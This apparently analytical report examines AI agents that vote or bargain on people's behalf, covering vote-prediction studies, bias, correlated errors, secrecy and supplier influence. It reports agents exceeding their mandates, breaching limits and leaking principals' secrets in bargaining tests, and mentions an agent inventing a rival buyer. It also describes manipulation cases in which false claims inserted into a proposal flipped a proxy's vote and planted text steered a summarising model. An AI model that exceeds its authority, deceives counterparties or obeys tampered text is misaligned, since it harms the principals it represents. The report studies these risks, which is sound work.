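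A cutoff based on confidence could catch difficult proposals that involve little money. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* cites a 2023 experiment by Small and colleagues, in which models that were shown some of a person's votes on policy statements predicted the rest accurately and were well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. If Dana's proxy were well calibrated, she could let it vote whenever it was more than 90% confident and have it ask her about everything else. But a model that is calibrated on familiar kinds of statements may be overconfident about unfamiliar ones. Schneier and Sanders suggest having the proxy guess its owner's answers to new questions and then check them with her, which would show her how far to trust it.

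Next, the delegate chooses how to vote and writes down its reasons. The choice depends on whether the developer told it to follow Dana's wishes or look after her interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares these two instructions by having models read a voter's biography and vote yes or no on policy proposals. In one example, the two instructions produce different votes for the same voter. Dana may want the workshop even though she would be better off if the DAO saved its money. Either vote would then be defensible, so she should know which instruction her proxy has.

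The delegate then notifies her and waits a day before casting the vote, so she can cancel it. If she doesn't read the message, perhaps because she is on a mountain with Ines or gets forty such messages a month and has stopped opening them, the delegate will vote without any check. Kirill could instead have it vote only after Dana confirms, but she would then have to do much of the work she wanted to avoid.

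After a day, the delegate casts the vote. In many DAOs, a program automatically carries out approved decisions, so they can be hard to undo. Capponi and colleagues note that some DAOs add a period for objections before the program acts.

### How well models have predicted votes

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested an early version of augmented democracy in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

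Even when both policies came from the same candidate, so the models couldn't predict by party line, they were right between 65% and 77% of the time. But the models had no data on the participants' earlier choices, so these results measure how well they predicted from group membership. A personal proxy should have more information about the person it represents.

All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without. When the researchers swapped the order of the two policies, some models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that language models weren't ready for full use in an augmented democracy. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

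Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues later built agents for Swiss lawmakers from two decades of votes, speeches and other parliamentary documents. Few citizens leave a record like that, and when the ballot is secret, the only way to check whether a proxy voted as a citizen would have is to ask that citizen.

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) looked at how models choose from a longer list. In an earlier experiment, 180 students had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. The researchers gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 the same task. In one version, each student picked five projects, and the researchers measured how much the model's picks overlapped with the student's. Telling GPT-4 about the student's district and interests raised the average overlap score from 0.18 to 0.30, or from roughly one and a half shared picks out of five to a little over two.

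This extra information also caused a problem, because GPT-4 stuck more closely to what the students had said about themselves than they did. The students gave only about half their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category. But when a student said she liked public transport, GPT-4 voted as if she cared about little else. The models' votes were also more uniform. When the students could approve as many projects as they liked, some approved two and others all 24, whereas GPT-4 typically approved about five.

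Yang and colleagues then reversed the order of the projects or their identification numbers. Each model still gave convincing reasons for its individual votes, but the group's ranking of the projects changed. Dana could not detect this problem by reading her delegate's reasons before the vote. Someone would have to rerun the vote with a different order and compare the totals.

Some much higher figures come from DAOs. Capponi and colleagues built an agent to vote on 3,383 real proposals from eight of them, and it agreed with the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. The agent isn't a replica, because it was instructed to choose whatever would most help the organisation grow in the long term. Most of the votes were also one-sided, with the winning option getting 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winner had no more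 than 60%, the agent's agreement with the outcome fell to 54.2%. A proxy is most likely to affect the result in close votes like these.

Voting with the winning side is also a poor test of a personal proxy. If Dana is usually in the minority, a proxy that always sided with the majority would misrepresent her on most votes.

To test a proxy on himself, Hall worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write an account of his views on how companies should be run, including his preference for transparency and his distrust of concentrated power. He then gave the proxy a real shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The proxy recommended voting no, as Hall would have done, for reasons he recognised as his own.

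Hall then added false claims about who supported the proposal to its text, and the delegate switched its vote to yes. Neither the request to Microsoft nor Hall's views had changed. He says that advanced models often detect this kind of tampering, but not always. He found a way to change the vote in about ten minutes, and he decided not to let the delegate vote unsupervised.

Hall also built an imitation of the advisory firm ISS and compared it with the firm's actual positions on 35 shareholder proposals. They agreed on over 90%, although small changes to his instructions noticeably altered the rate. The imitation was harder to sway than a model without the ISS instructions, but he still got it to reverse its position on one proposal by presenting the request differently. His trials are small, and the personal delegate was tested on only one proposal, but they show that a proxy can represent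 its principal correctly on the original text and still vote the wrong way when the wording changes.

### When errors cancel and when they change the winner

Suppose 52 of every 100 members support a motion, and each member has a proxy. If the proxies are 85% accurate for supporters and opponents alike, they cast yes votes for 85% of the 52 supporters, which is 44.2 votes. They also wrongly cast yes votes for 15% of the 48 opponents, which adds 7.2. Measured support is 51.4%, so the motion passes, as it would if the members voted themselves.

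Now suppose the proxies are right for 80% of supporters and 90% of opponents. Supporters' proxies cast 41.6 yes votes and opponents' proxies cast 4.8. Measured support is 46.4%, and the motion fails.

| | Members | Yes votes with 85% accuracy for both sides | Yes votes with 80% accuracy for supporters, 90% for opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 52 | 44.2 | 41.6 |
| Opponents | 48 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
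| Total yes | | 51.4 | 46.4 |

The second set of proxies is right for 84.8% of all members, almost as often as the first. The two sets produce opposite results, but a test that measured only overall accuracy would hardly distinguish them.

The general formula is

measured support = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

where s is the true share of supporters, a is the proxies' accuracy for supporters and b is their accuracy for opponents. When a and b are equal, errors on the two sides partly cancel. They shrink the winner's margin, but they don't change the expected winner as long as the proxies are right more than half the time. With 85% accuracy, a lead of 2 points over the halfway mark becomes a lead of 1.4.

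When a is 80% and b is 90%, measured support reaches half only when true support reaches about 57.1%, so a motion that 55% of members support would normally fail. If the accuracies were reversed, a motion with only 45% support would normally pass. The proxies' errors in effect change the majority a motion needs, without a vote to change it.

The effect is smaller if only some members use proxies. In the example, the proxies lower support by 5.6 points when every member uses them. If the users are representative of all members and the rest cast their own votes, the result flips once about 36% of members use proxies.

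### Why proxies built on one model err together

If thousands of proxies run on the same model, they share the default answers it gives when a person's record contains little information.

Suppose 52% of members support a motion and the model's default is to vote no. For simplicity, suppose also that each proxy votes correctly when its member's record covers the subject and votes no when it doesn't, and that the record is too thin for one in ten members on each side. The default is correct for opponents with thin records, but it turns a tenth of the supporters' votes into no votes, which cuts the yes vote to 46.8%. The motion fails even though the proxies voted correctly for almost 95% of the members.

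If the proxies had tossed a coin for the same members, they would have voted wrongly for about half of them on each side. Measured support would have been 51.8%, and the motion would have passed. Coin tosses would have produced about as many errors in total as the default does, but the errors would have fallen on both sides and nearly canceled.

*From Delegates to Trustees* includes a simple way to find a model's default answer. The researchers asked the model to vote as a particular person, and also asked whether it would support the policy when answering as itself. An organisation could ask the second question before each vote, then check whether the proxies' mistakes lean towards that answer.

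*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested which party a single model would recommend to respondents to a German election survey, given their policy preferences and priorities. The recommendations were one-sided. The model recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, although only 15% reported voting for that party, and it rarely recommended Die Linke or the BSW.

Some of this gap may exist because people don't vote on policy alone, or because some don't admit to voting for the AfD. But neither explanation accounts for the nine-point difference between the system's recommendations and those of the study's expert model, a separate method that recommended the AfD to 20%. The study dealt with advice, and a proxy trained on someone's past votes might do better. Still, if people had handed their votes to this system, the AfD would have received nearly twice the share that the same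 people reported giving it.

The same model can also be biased in different directions on different motions. Suppose that on half of them it casts the right vote for 80% of supporters and 90% of opponents, and on the other half the figures are reversed. Across all motions, it is 85% accurate for both sides and looks unbiased. On each motion, however, its errors shift thousands of votes in one direction, which can flip a close result. Testers therefore need to measure accuracy for supporters and opponents separately on each kind of motion.

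Someone who tampers with a proposal can cause the same problem deliberately. A campaign to mislead human voters has to persuade them one group at a time, and they may warn each other. Proxies built on one model may all react to altered text in the same way. Hall imagines that three systems might one day cast 80% of shareholders' proxy votes. Companies and activists would then have good reason to study those systems and word their proposals to suit them.

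### Why more voters or more models may not help

If proxies make random, independent mistakes, chance can easily decide a close vote among 100 members, but it matters much less among 10,000. The table gives the approximate probability that the motion from the earlier example, which has 52% support and so should pass, wins a majority of the proxies' votes.

| Members | 85% accuracy for both sides | 80% for supporters, 90% for opponents |
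|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 88% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | Almost zero |

When the proxies are unequally accurate, a small organisation may still get the right result by luck. A large one almost certainly won't, because the total gets closer to 46.4% as the number of votes grows. Its managers might trust the result more because so many votes went into it.

The table also assumes that proxies err independently, which is unlikely if they share a model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied groups of AI agents that decide whether to approve or reject the same case. If the agents erred independently and were each right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group would rarely be wrong. In Li and Hai's mathematical model, shared errors keep the majority's error rate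 from falling below a certain level, no matter how many agents are added.

Li and Hai then estimated an extended version of the model from 174,384 votes by 28 language models. They fitted it to half of the test items and used it to predict the groups' losses from mistakes on the other half. On a scale where 1 means a perfect fit, the predictions scored 0.967 when the model allowed for shared errors and 0.840 when it assumed independence. Li and Hai's agents were all looking for one correct answer, whereas Ines's proxy and Tomas's proxy may need to vote differently, so the scores don't measure how large the problem would be for personal proxies. The results do show that using different language models doesn't make errors independent.

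Combining models helps if their biases point in different directions. In the Brazilian study, the majority prediction of several models worked no better than single models. Hall recommends that companies offer models with a range of political leanings and let users choose among them. This could spread the errors across both sides, but users might not choose evenly and might not know how their model leans on the DAO's next grant.

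Some systems ask a model several times how a person would vote and then cast the most frequent answer. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which simulates the electorates of three American presidential elections, explains why better individual predictions may not improve the total under this method. Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100 similar voters a 60% chance of voting yes. About 60 of them would vote yes, but the system casts 100 yes votes because yes is the likeliest answer for each voter. More information could raise each estimate to 65% without changing the total, while a drop from 51% to 49% would switch all 100 votes.

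The paper shows that adding up the probabilities avoids these jumps, and here would give a total of 60. It also proves that if several models' totals are each within a certain distance of the truth, any weighted average of them is within that distance too. Averaging may not reduce the error, though. If every total is five points too low, the average is also five points too low.

Adding probabilities works for a forecaster, but a proxy usually has to cast a single vote. Dana's proxy can't vote 0.6 in favour unless the organisation allows split votes. It could vote yes with a 60% probability, and if every proxy did this, the group's total would be closer to 60. But some proxies would then cast the vote they had estimated to be less likely, and Dana presumably wants the best guess about her own vote.

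Accepting some proxy error can still be reasonable, because abstention can also distort results. Suppose again that 52 of 100 members support a motion, but only 60% of them vote, compared with 70% of opponents. The count is 31.2 to 33.6, so the motion fails even though no AI is involved. Proxies would be an improvement if they introduced less bias than they removed.

*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) tested this possibility by simulation. It created more than 50,000 AI personas from real voters' profiles to stand in for people who had abstained, in 363 scenarios based on national elections and on votes about public budgets. The personas were more effective at representing abstainers than at replacing voters chosen regardless of whether they would abstain. Some projects won only when the personas voted, and these kept their place more reliably under what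 the study calls fair voting methods than under ordinary majority voting. An organisation may therefore be able to limit the effect of proxy errors by changing how it counts votes. This helps less with a yes-or-no question such as the courtyard sale, where one side has to lose.

An organisation could also check its proxies by asking a random sample of members how they would have voted and comparing their answers with their proxies' votes, separately for supporters and opponents. If the proxies proved 80% accurate for supporters and 90% for opponents, it could use the formula to work back from the measured 46.4% to true support of 52%. But an estimate based on a sample of 400 members would typically be off by about two and a half points in either direction, which is too imprecise to settle a vote this close. The organisation would do better to accept the proxies' result only when their known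 errors could not plausibly have reversed it, and otherwise to ask the members themselves to vote.

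## Whether a replica may take a citizen's place

If Dana's proxy never made a mistake, the DAO would get the same result whether she or the proxy voted. But she might still have lost something by not voting herself, and members who were outvoted might still have grounds to complain.

### The case for replicas

Few people take part in the decisions that affect them. When they leave a decision to others, a small number of delegates end up with many votes and know little about what each person wants. The argument for replicas is that a replica of each citizen would reflect more of her views, so a vote among replicas would represent people better than present arrangements do.

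*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal: every citizen would have an AI agent that reads each proposed law and votes on it. Citizens would decide how much freedom their agents have and could step in on any matter. Lavi assumes that engineers will first have solved problems such as bias and invented facts, so the proposal concerns what would be right if the technology worked.

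Few people take part, and those who stay away do so for different reasons. Fund managers such as Vanguard usually vote the shares they hold for their investors. When Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy for their shares, only 2% of those eligible did so, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. Those who ignored the offer may have been content with Vanguard's judgement, or may have had no view at all. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a tenants' committee that approves a rent increase while most tenants find out afterwards. A tenant who missed the meeting because she was at work probably has a view that a replica could represent. But someone who won't choose from a short list of voting policies may not sit through an interview with a replica either.

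Human delegates concentrate power. In liquid democracy, a voter can give her vote to someone she trusts, who can pass it on again. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that votes already gather in a few hands in DAOs, and that one capable AI agent could collect many more. It also cites two experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and in which liquid democracy did worse than having everyone vote. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that delegation did worse than letting people abstain. None of this research tested replicas, and Lavi's scheme prevents votes from accumulating by giving each agent only one. But if people already delegate too readily, they will be even more tempted to delegate to a replica that votes without any effort on their part.

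The claim that a replica would represent more of each person's views is more convincing. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* describes an investor who generally supports climate measures but makes exceptions for the industry she works in. No ready-made policy fits her, and her fund manager knows nothing about her. Even a replica that got some of her votes wrong might represent her better than the manager does. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, oppose giving language models a formal role in democratic decisions, but they accept that politicians often represent their voters badly and that the experiment is worth running.

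### Whether a vote is a personal act

Some people would object that voting, like sitting an exam, is something a person has to do herself. Existing law only partly supports this objection.

Germany's Federal Elections Act requires voters to vote personally and forbids representatives from voting for them. Voters who cannot read, or whose disability prevents them from marking the ballot, may have help, but only technical help in expressing a choice they have already made. This rule might allow an assistant to fill in the ballot as instructed, but it would not allow a replica to work out the voter's choice.

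Britain lets a voter who can't get to the polling station appoint a proxy to vote for her. The proxy must be eligible to vote and may act for at most four people, no more than two of whom can be ordinary voters living in the country. Because the ballot is secret, she can't check that the proxy voted as she asked.

Company law is much looser. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a shareholder may appoint a proxy to attend a meeting, speak and vote for her. The proxy must follow any instructions she gives, but she can also leave the decision to him. The Act sets no limit on how many shareholders one proxy may represent.

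Legislatures have allowed proxies mainly to deliver decisions that absent members have already made. From May 2020 to January 2023, an absent member of the US House of Representatives could vote through a colleague, who needed exact instructions for each vote and could act for no more than ten absent members. The British House of Commons lets members who are on parental leave or seriously ill vote through a colleague.

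So a vote can belong to someone who didn't cast it, but all these rules require the proxy to be a person. They make up for the voter's absence by having the proxy either deliver a decision she has already made or, as someone she has chosen, use his judgement and explain himself to her afterwards. When Dana's replica predicts her view on a grant she has never heard of, it has no decision to deliver, and it can't answer for its choice as a colleague could. A shareholder could probably let software fill in and send her proxy form, since the law would tend to treat the software as her tool, but the form would still have to name a person as proxy.

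Parliament could change these rules and let citizens appoint replicas to vote on their behalf. As with Tomas, the appointment would then give the vote its authority, however accurate the prediction was. The objection therefore has to rest on a purpose of voting beyond recording what people want.

### Forming a view by taking part

Lazar and Manuali list six things that democracy achieves. It treats citizens as equals, gives those in power their authority and holds them to account, and lets people develop civic virtue by taking part. It also gives the losers a reason to accept a result, lets people change their views by dealing with one another, and draws on what many different people know.

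Lazar and Manuali argue that a replica undermines several of the benefits of taking part in politics. Nobody develops civic virtue by sending an AI agent to take part for her. A replica built from a survey also treats the person's views as fixed. Its builder could survey her again, but she still wouldn't meet people who disagree with her. Lazar and Manuali think such meetings are valuable in themselves and because they lead to better decisions.

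Suppose Ines comes to the cooperative's meeting determined to vote against selling the courtyard. A neighbour explains that he can't afford his share of the roof repairs without the money from the sale. Ines suggests leasing half the courtyard instead, and several people on both sides like the idea. If her replica had voted for her, it might have opposed the sale just as she would have, but she would not have heard about the roof, and the meeting might not have considered a lease.

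The natural reply is that most absent people would have been absent anyway. If Ines is on her mountain, a replica's vote doesn't deprive her of a conversation. This is a good reply unless having a replica makes her stop coming when she could. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* recognises this danger, but it also suggests that a representative could draw shareholders in by explaining an unexpected vote or pointing out a proposal they would care about.

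Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, compared taking part with being represented. They asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one, she argued her own case in a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed her and then argued for her. In the third, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the budget without discussion.

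Participants' average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.6 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single AI. They rated speaking for themselves and being represented about equally fair. Their preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points when they took part and by 13.9 when an agent represented them.

That gap is small, so being represented doesn't seem to stop people from changing their views. However, people often change their answers when asked twice, and the study had no group that waited and answered again without taking part, so part of both shifts may be noise. More importantly, the people who spoke for themselves spoke only to AI agents, so the study can't show what Ines and her neighbour gain from meeting each other. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare being represented with a discussion among humans,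 opinions split evenly, and one participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that losers would accept a result produced by AI agents. Everybody understands a majority vote, and people who see that they lost one have a reason to accept it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise argues that legitimacy depends on informed consent, so the rules must be evident to everyone. This is a strong objection to a system in which a model writes the group's decision, but a weaker one to replicas that cast ordinary votes, because anyone can still count those. It would be unclear how each replica reached its vote, but human voters don't have to explain theirs either. Even so, a household that lost the courtyard money by one vote would find it harder to accept the result if Ines told them she had never looked at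 the proposal.

### Secrecy and pressure

A secret ballot keeps a vote private and prevents the voter from proving how she voted. An employer who bribes or threatens her can't tell whether she obeyed, so he has less reason to try. A replica could leave a record of its vote and its reasons, and anyone with access to the replica could ask it how it would vote next time.

Lavi answers that armies and banks already protect their most sensitive business online, that people care less about political privacy than they used to, and that they would have less to fear in a society where power was evenly spread. These answers are weak. Encryption keeps out strangers, but it doesn't help a woman whose husband tells her to unlock her phone. People who post their politics online choose what to reveal. And a husband or landlord can pressure a voter even in a country whose government threatens nobody.

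Existing rules allow some of this risk. A proxy voter in Britain knows which box he marked, and someone can stand over a postal voter while she fills in her ballot. But giving everybody a replica would extend the risk to the whole electorate.

It is hard to design a system that avoids this problem, because the owner also needs the record of the votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* recommends telling shareholders how their representative voted and why, so that they can correct it. If the system deleted the record of each vote to protect Dana from pressure, she couldn't find out whether her proxy had been misrepresenting her for a year.

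### The influence of the supplier

If a million citizens use replicas built on one company's model, the company can affect a million votes without having any of its own. Low and Duys warn that a representative whose owner never corrects it comes to reflect the firm that built the model. Errors the replicas share can swing a count even if the replicas only vote. If they also argue with one another, the supplier has another way to influence the result.

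Anthis and colleagues measured agents' influence in 5,947 simulated budget discussions, with AI-generated characters in place of real people. Agents brought the group's budget closer to what their character wanted when they were told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures, and when they spoke later in the discussion. Agents on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. So giving each person one agent doesn't give everyone equal influence if the agents deliberate before they vote. In the study with real people, 80% were at least moderately worried that someone would exploit such a system.

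Outsiders can also interfere by writing contributions designed to steer the model that summarises the debate. Such text can amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus. Gudiño-Rosero studied these attacks using opinions from a British deliberation experiment and tested defences, including software that detects such contributions.

The usual answer to the risk of one firm steering everyone is to let people choose their supplier, and Lavi points to open-source models that nobody has to rent from a large company. Choice would make such steering harder, but it might not make the replicas more individual. On Habermolt, the platform that Low and Duys built, some users ran their own agents, presumably on a wider range of models. Low and colleagues found that these agents' opinions were about as similar to one another as those of the platform's own agents. The average similarity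 was 0.747 among the users' agents and 0.745 among the platform's, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Choice also allows a richer citizen to pay for a more persuasive agent. Equal turns don't solve this, because every agent in the simulated discussions already sent one message per round. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget, such as up to ten messages to send at any point in the discussion, but they haven't tested how this would affect influence.

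Lavi worries most that only people in power could set up the system, and that they would have to give up their power to do so. Lavi offers no solution, but bets that developing the model gives it a chance of being adopted that it would not otherwise have.

### Representatives that produce the same outcome

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer an exact definition of a good representative. They argue that it would be too strict to require the replica to say just what the person would say, because many differences in wording have no effect on the decision. Comparing individual replies can also be too lenient, because small errors may grow over several rounds of discussion. They therefore compare the results of the whole process. In simplified form:

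gap = largest value of |V(person) − V(replica)|

V is the average value of the outcome to the participants, and the maximum is taken over all the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration. A good representative keeps the gap close to zero.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this on data from 2,290 people in Britain, who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on. Each person then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers used most of the 1,662 discussions to train models to write the criticisms, then tested the models on 330 discussions with people and questions that were not in the training data.

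In one discussion about taxing wealth, a participant had written that an overly severe tax would drive rich people out of the country. The smaller trained model only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. The larger one agreed but warned, much as the participant had, that a severe tax would make people leave. When criticism from trained models replaced one person's or everyone's, the estimated value of the final statements fell little or not at all. Untrained models did significantly worse.

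Another model estimated those values, and no human judged the new statements. Each person had already written her own opinion, and the replicas replaced only the criticisms that followed. Jarrett and colleagues say they want to simulate discussions to improve the procedures, and don't propose to replace human accountability.

The definition also has a weakness as a test of whether someone has been represented, because a bad replica can pass if the procedure ignores its input. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, the judging model rated the final statements about equally similar to the originals whichever replica had written it, probably because the mediator tends to ignore unusual criticisms. Similarly, if a vote passes by 30 to 10, a replica that votes against its owner's wishes doesn't change the outcome, but she would still object to it. Equivalent outcomes support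 the claim that replicas can carry people's views into a decision, but they don't answer the objections about taking part, secrecy or suppliers.

### Habermolt and the right to revise

Habermolt gives its users more control. A user can read and edit the memory that her agent builds from interviewing her. The agent looks through the open discussions at intervals she sets and joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent her. She can also send it to a particular discussion, and it interviews her on that subject first. The agents submit opinions, propose statements for the group and rank all the statements. The platform picks the winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

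An owner can rewrite or withdraw anything her agent has said, and the platform then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her the action that a model rates most likely to have misrepresented her. These features answer the complaint that replicas treat views as fixed. But only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Perhaps the others were satisfied, but Low and Duys think people don't bother to check when nothing depends on the outcome. If they are right, users might check more carefully in a real vote, though Dana, who gets forty notices a month, might not.

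If an owner corrects her agent's memory, the correction affects what the agent says next but doesn't change the opinions it has already given in other discussions. She has to find and fix those by hand, and the more the agent has done for her, the more there are to fix. The platform also can't tell whether she revised an opinion because the agent misrepresented her or because she changed her mind.

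The interview can shape a view as well as record it. Low and Duys give the example of a parent asked about banning social media for children under 15, who leans towards the ban when asked about children's mental health and against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The winning statements also tend to be bland. Low and colleagues used AI models to judge ten ways of producing them. Habermolt's method did best at producing statements that the agents' owners would recognise as representing them, but these statements scored only 1.5 to 2.2 out of 5 for whether a policymaker could act on them.

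Low and colleagues leave open whether being represented changes the owner's views. Habermolt therefore answers the objection about fixed views only for people who use the controls, and it does little about people's loss of contact with one another. Low and Duys accept that learning someone's preferences falls far short of having a mandate to act for her. They defend such agents for decisions in which people would otherwise take no part, and don't want them to replace people who already take part.

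### An election, a shareholder vote and a small grant

A replica can give advice, draft a ballot that counts only if its owner confirms it, or cast the ballot automatically. Kirill's delegate, which votes after a day unless its owner cancels, comes close to automatic voting. Experience with Habermolt suggests that few owners would intervene.

The case for an automatic ballot is weak in a national election. Voting every few years takes little time compared with following hundreds of bills, and postal ballots or human proxies already help many people who can't get to a polling station. The benefit would be small, and an automatic ballot would end the voter's secrecy and give the supplier influence over who governs. Advice is easier to defend. Lazar and Manuali would welcome language models that explain politics in simpler words or translate it for citizens who struggle with the national language.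 A model that recommends a party can still be biased, however. A draft ballot is acceptable if the voter takes it into the booth as a note to herself, because she can ignore it there without leaving a trace. Connecting the draft to an online ballot would remove that protection.

Lavi's plan for votes on every law is different, because nobody could carefully confirm so many drafts. Most citizens would either approve them unread or let the agent vote. A parliament could instead consult the replicas to learn what people might think and leave the decision to members whom voters can remove.

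Shareholder votes are a better place to use replicas. An investor's fund manager will vote her shares whether or not she takes part, and company law already allows proxies to use their own judgement. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes estimating each investor's support for a motion and weighting it by how much she has invested. If the weighted support came to 60%, the fund could cast 60% of its votes in favour or vote them all with the majority. The manager would treat the replicas' output as advice and remain responsible for the vote, and a mistake about one small investor would have little effect. The fund could also send each investor a notice and let her override the estimate for her share.

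The paper also suggests that the replica could predict how she would vote after studying the proposal, but this makes the arrangement harder to justify. She can check a prediction of her present view against what she thinks now, but she can't easily check what she would think after a week of reading. As an alternative, the paper discusses an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors, who would hear from experts, debate the difficult trade-offs and write guidelines for the fund. Few investors could take part, but those who did could change each other's minds. A fund could use replicas for routine motions and an assembly for the guidelines.

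Dana's DAO has the best case for automatic ballots. A vote on a $4,000 workshop grant is routine, and a mistake does little harm. Many DAOs also publish their votes already, so a proxy adds less to the risk that members will be pressured over how they vote. If Dana has capped the total her delegate may approve and can switch it off, the delegate could reasonably vote on such grants without asking her. For a large grant, or one unlike those she has judged before, it would be better for the delegate to draft a vote for her to confirm. If she doesn't confirm it, the DAO should count her as absent. Members should cast their own votes on the rules that govern the delegates, including any proposal to raise the delegates' spending limits.

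## Replicas that negotiate

Dana's delegate could only vote yes or no on a grant somebody else had proposed. A replica that negotiates helps set the terms with someone who wants different ones. It may have to keep its principal's secrets, decide when to give way, or leave without a deal. If it copies her closely, it may get her a worse result.

### The bargaining mandate

Suppose Hanna is selling a used cargo bike. She hopes for 1,200 dollars but would accept 900. Before a software agent can haggle for her, she needs to give it a bargaining mandate, which sets the terms on which it may commit her. In the mandate, she states her goal of getting as much as she can by the end of the month. She also sets her reservation price, the worst deal she would still accept, at 900 dollars. She lists the concessions the agent may make, such as lowering the price or including the rain cover, but doesn't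 allow it to promise repairs. She also specifies when the agent must stop and ask her, for example if a buyer wants to pay in instalments.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether AI agents keep to a mandate of this kind. The agents bargained for simulated principals over refunds, hospital bills, second-hand sales and similar matters. They could accept good offers on their own, but had to ask the principal about offers closer to the reservation price and refuse anything worse. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through.

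A negotiation counted as a success if the agent reached the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. Success rates across the 17 models ranged from 6% to 75%, and 48% of the agreements they reached breached at least one duty. A completed sale is therefore weak evidence that the agent did as it was told. Liu tested freely downloadable models with little or no extended reasoning, so the strongest current systems may do better.

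The models also revealed the reservation price in 2% to 80% of cases. To measure the effect, Liu took a simple rule-based agent that normally won 70% of the available gain for its principal and added one sentence stating the principal's reservation price. The scripted opponent then offered exactly that price, so the principal gained nothing. Liu notes that real AI opponents often fail to exploit such a disclosure.

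Keeping this secret is especially awkward for a replica. If a friend asked Hanna what she would take for the bike, she would say 900, and a builder who wants the replica to answer as she does will want it to say the same. If the replica also answers her routine messages, a buyer could learn the figure by asking before the bargaining starts.

### Bargaining as she would, or for her benefit

People usually vote for the outcome they want, but someone who would settle for 950 dollars may want a better deal. How people bargain also depends on their nerve, skill and patience, so a proxy that bargains as Hanna would may do worse for her than one that pursues her goal directly.

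Suppose Hanna has sold a dozen things online, and her messages show that she drops her price as soon as a buyer hesitates. A replica trained on those messages asks the buyer, Omar, for 1,200. When he offers 850, it comes down to 1,000, and they settle at 950. An ordinary AI agent with the same mandate but no knowledge of her habits mentions the new battery, lowers the price in small steps and gets 1,100.

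Both prices are above her limit. Hanna put the software in charge of the sale, so Omar could probably hold her to either price under the rules on apparent authority. If she told it to "get as much as you can", the replica had the power to accept 950 but did the job badly, as Tomas did when he voted for Ines. If she told it to "bargain the way I would", she authorised the 950, and the agent that got 1,100 ignored her instruction, though the higher price benefited her.

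Most people who gave the second instruction would probably mean that the agent should share their values, without thinking about their habit of giving in. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of loyalty in AI agents, counts giving in as a failure. It calls this capitulation, defined as conceding the principal's position under pressure, such as an ultimatum or false urgency. A perfect replica of Hanna would capitulate because she does, so it would score well for fidelity and badly for loyalty.

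Imitation still has some merit. The agent negotiates with Omar in Hanna's name, and she may have to face him afterwards. An agent that pursues only the best price might invent a rival buyer, which she would be ashamed to do. If a supplier decides what counts as benefiting her, it may leave out things she cares about.

Seeming generous may be one of those things. Suppose Omar is a neighbour and his goodwill is worth 200 dollars to Hanna. If the lower price earns that goodwill and the higher one doesn't, the sale at 950 is worth 1,150 to her, more than the sale at 1,100. In that case, her early concessions were part of what she wanted. If she made them because she was nervous, a replica that copies them gains her nothing. Her old messages look the same in both cases, so somebody has to ask her. It is also unclear how much credit Omar would give her for a discount he knew software had granted.

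If Hanna hasn't said how she wants to bargain, the better default is for her agent to seek the higher price, using only methods she would be willing to use herself. This fits agency law, which requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. Her agent could also be as friendly as she is and still hold out for 1,100. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) points out that a designer can set an agent's warmth and dominance independently and hold them steady, whereas people tend to trade one for the other.

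### Experiments with bargaining agents

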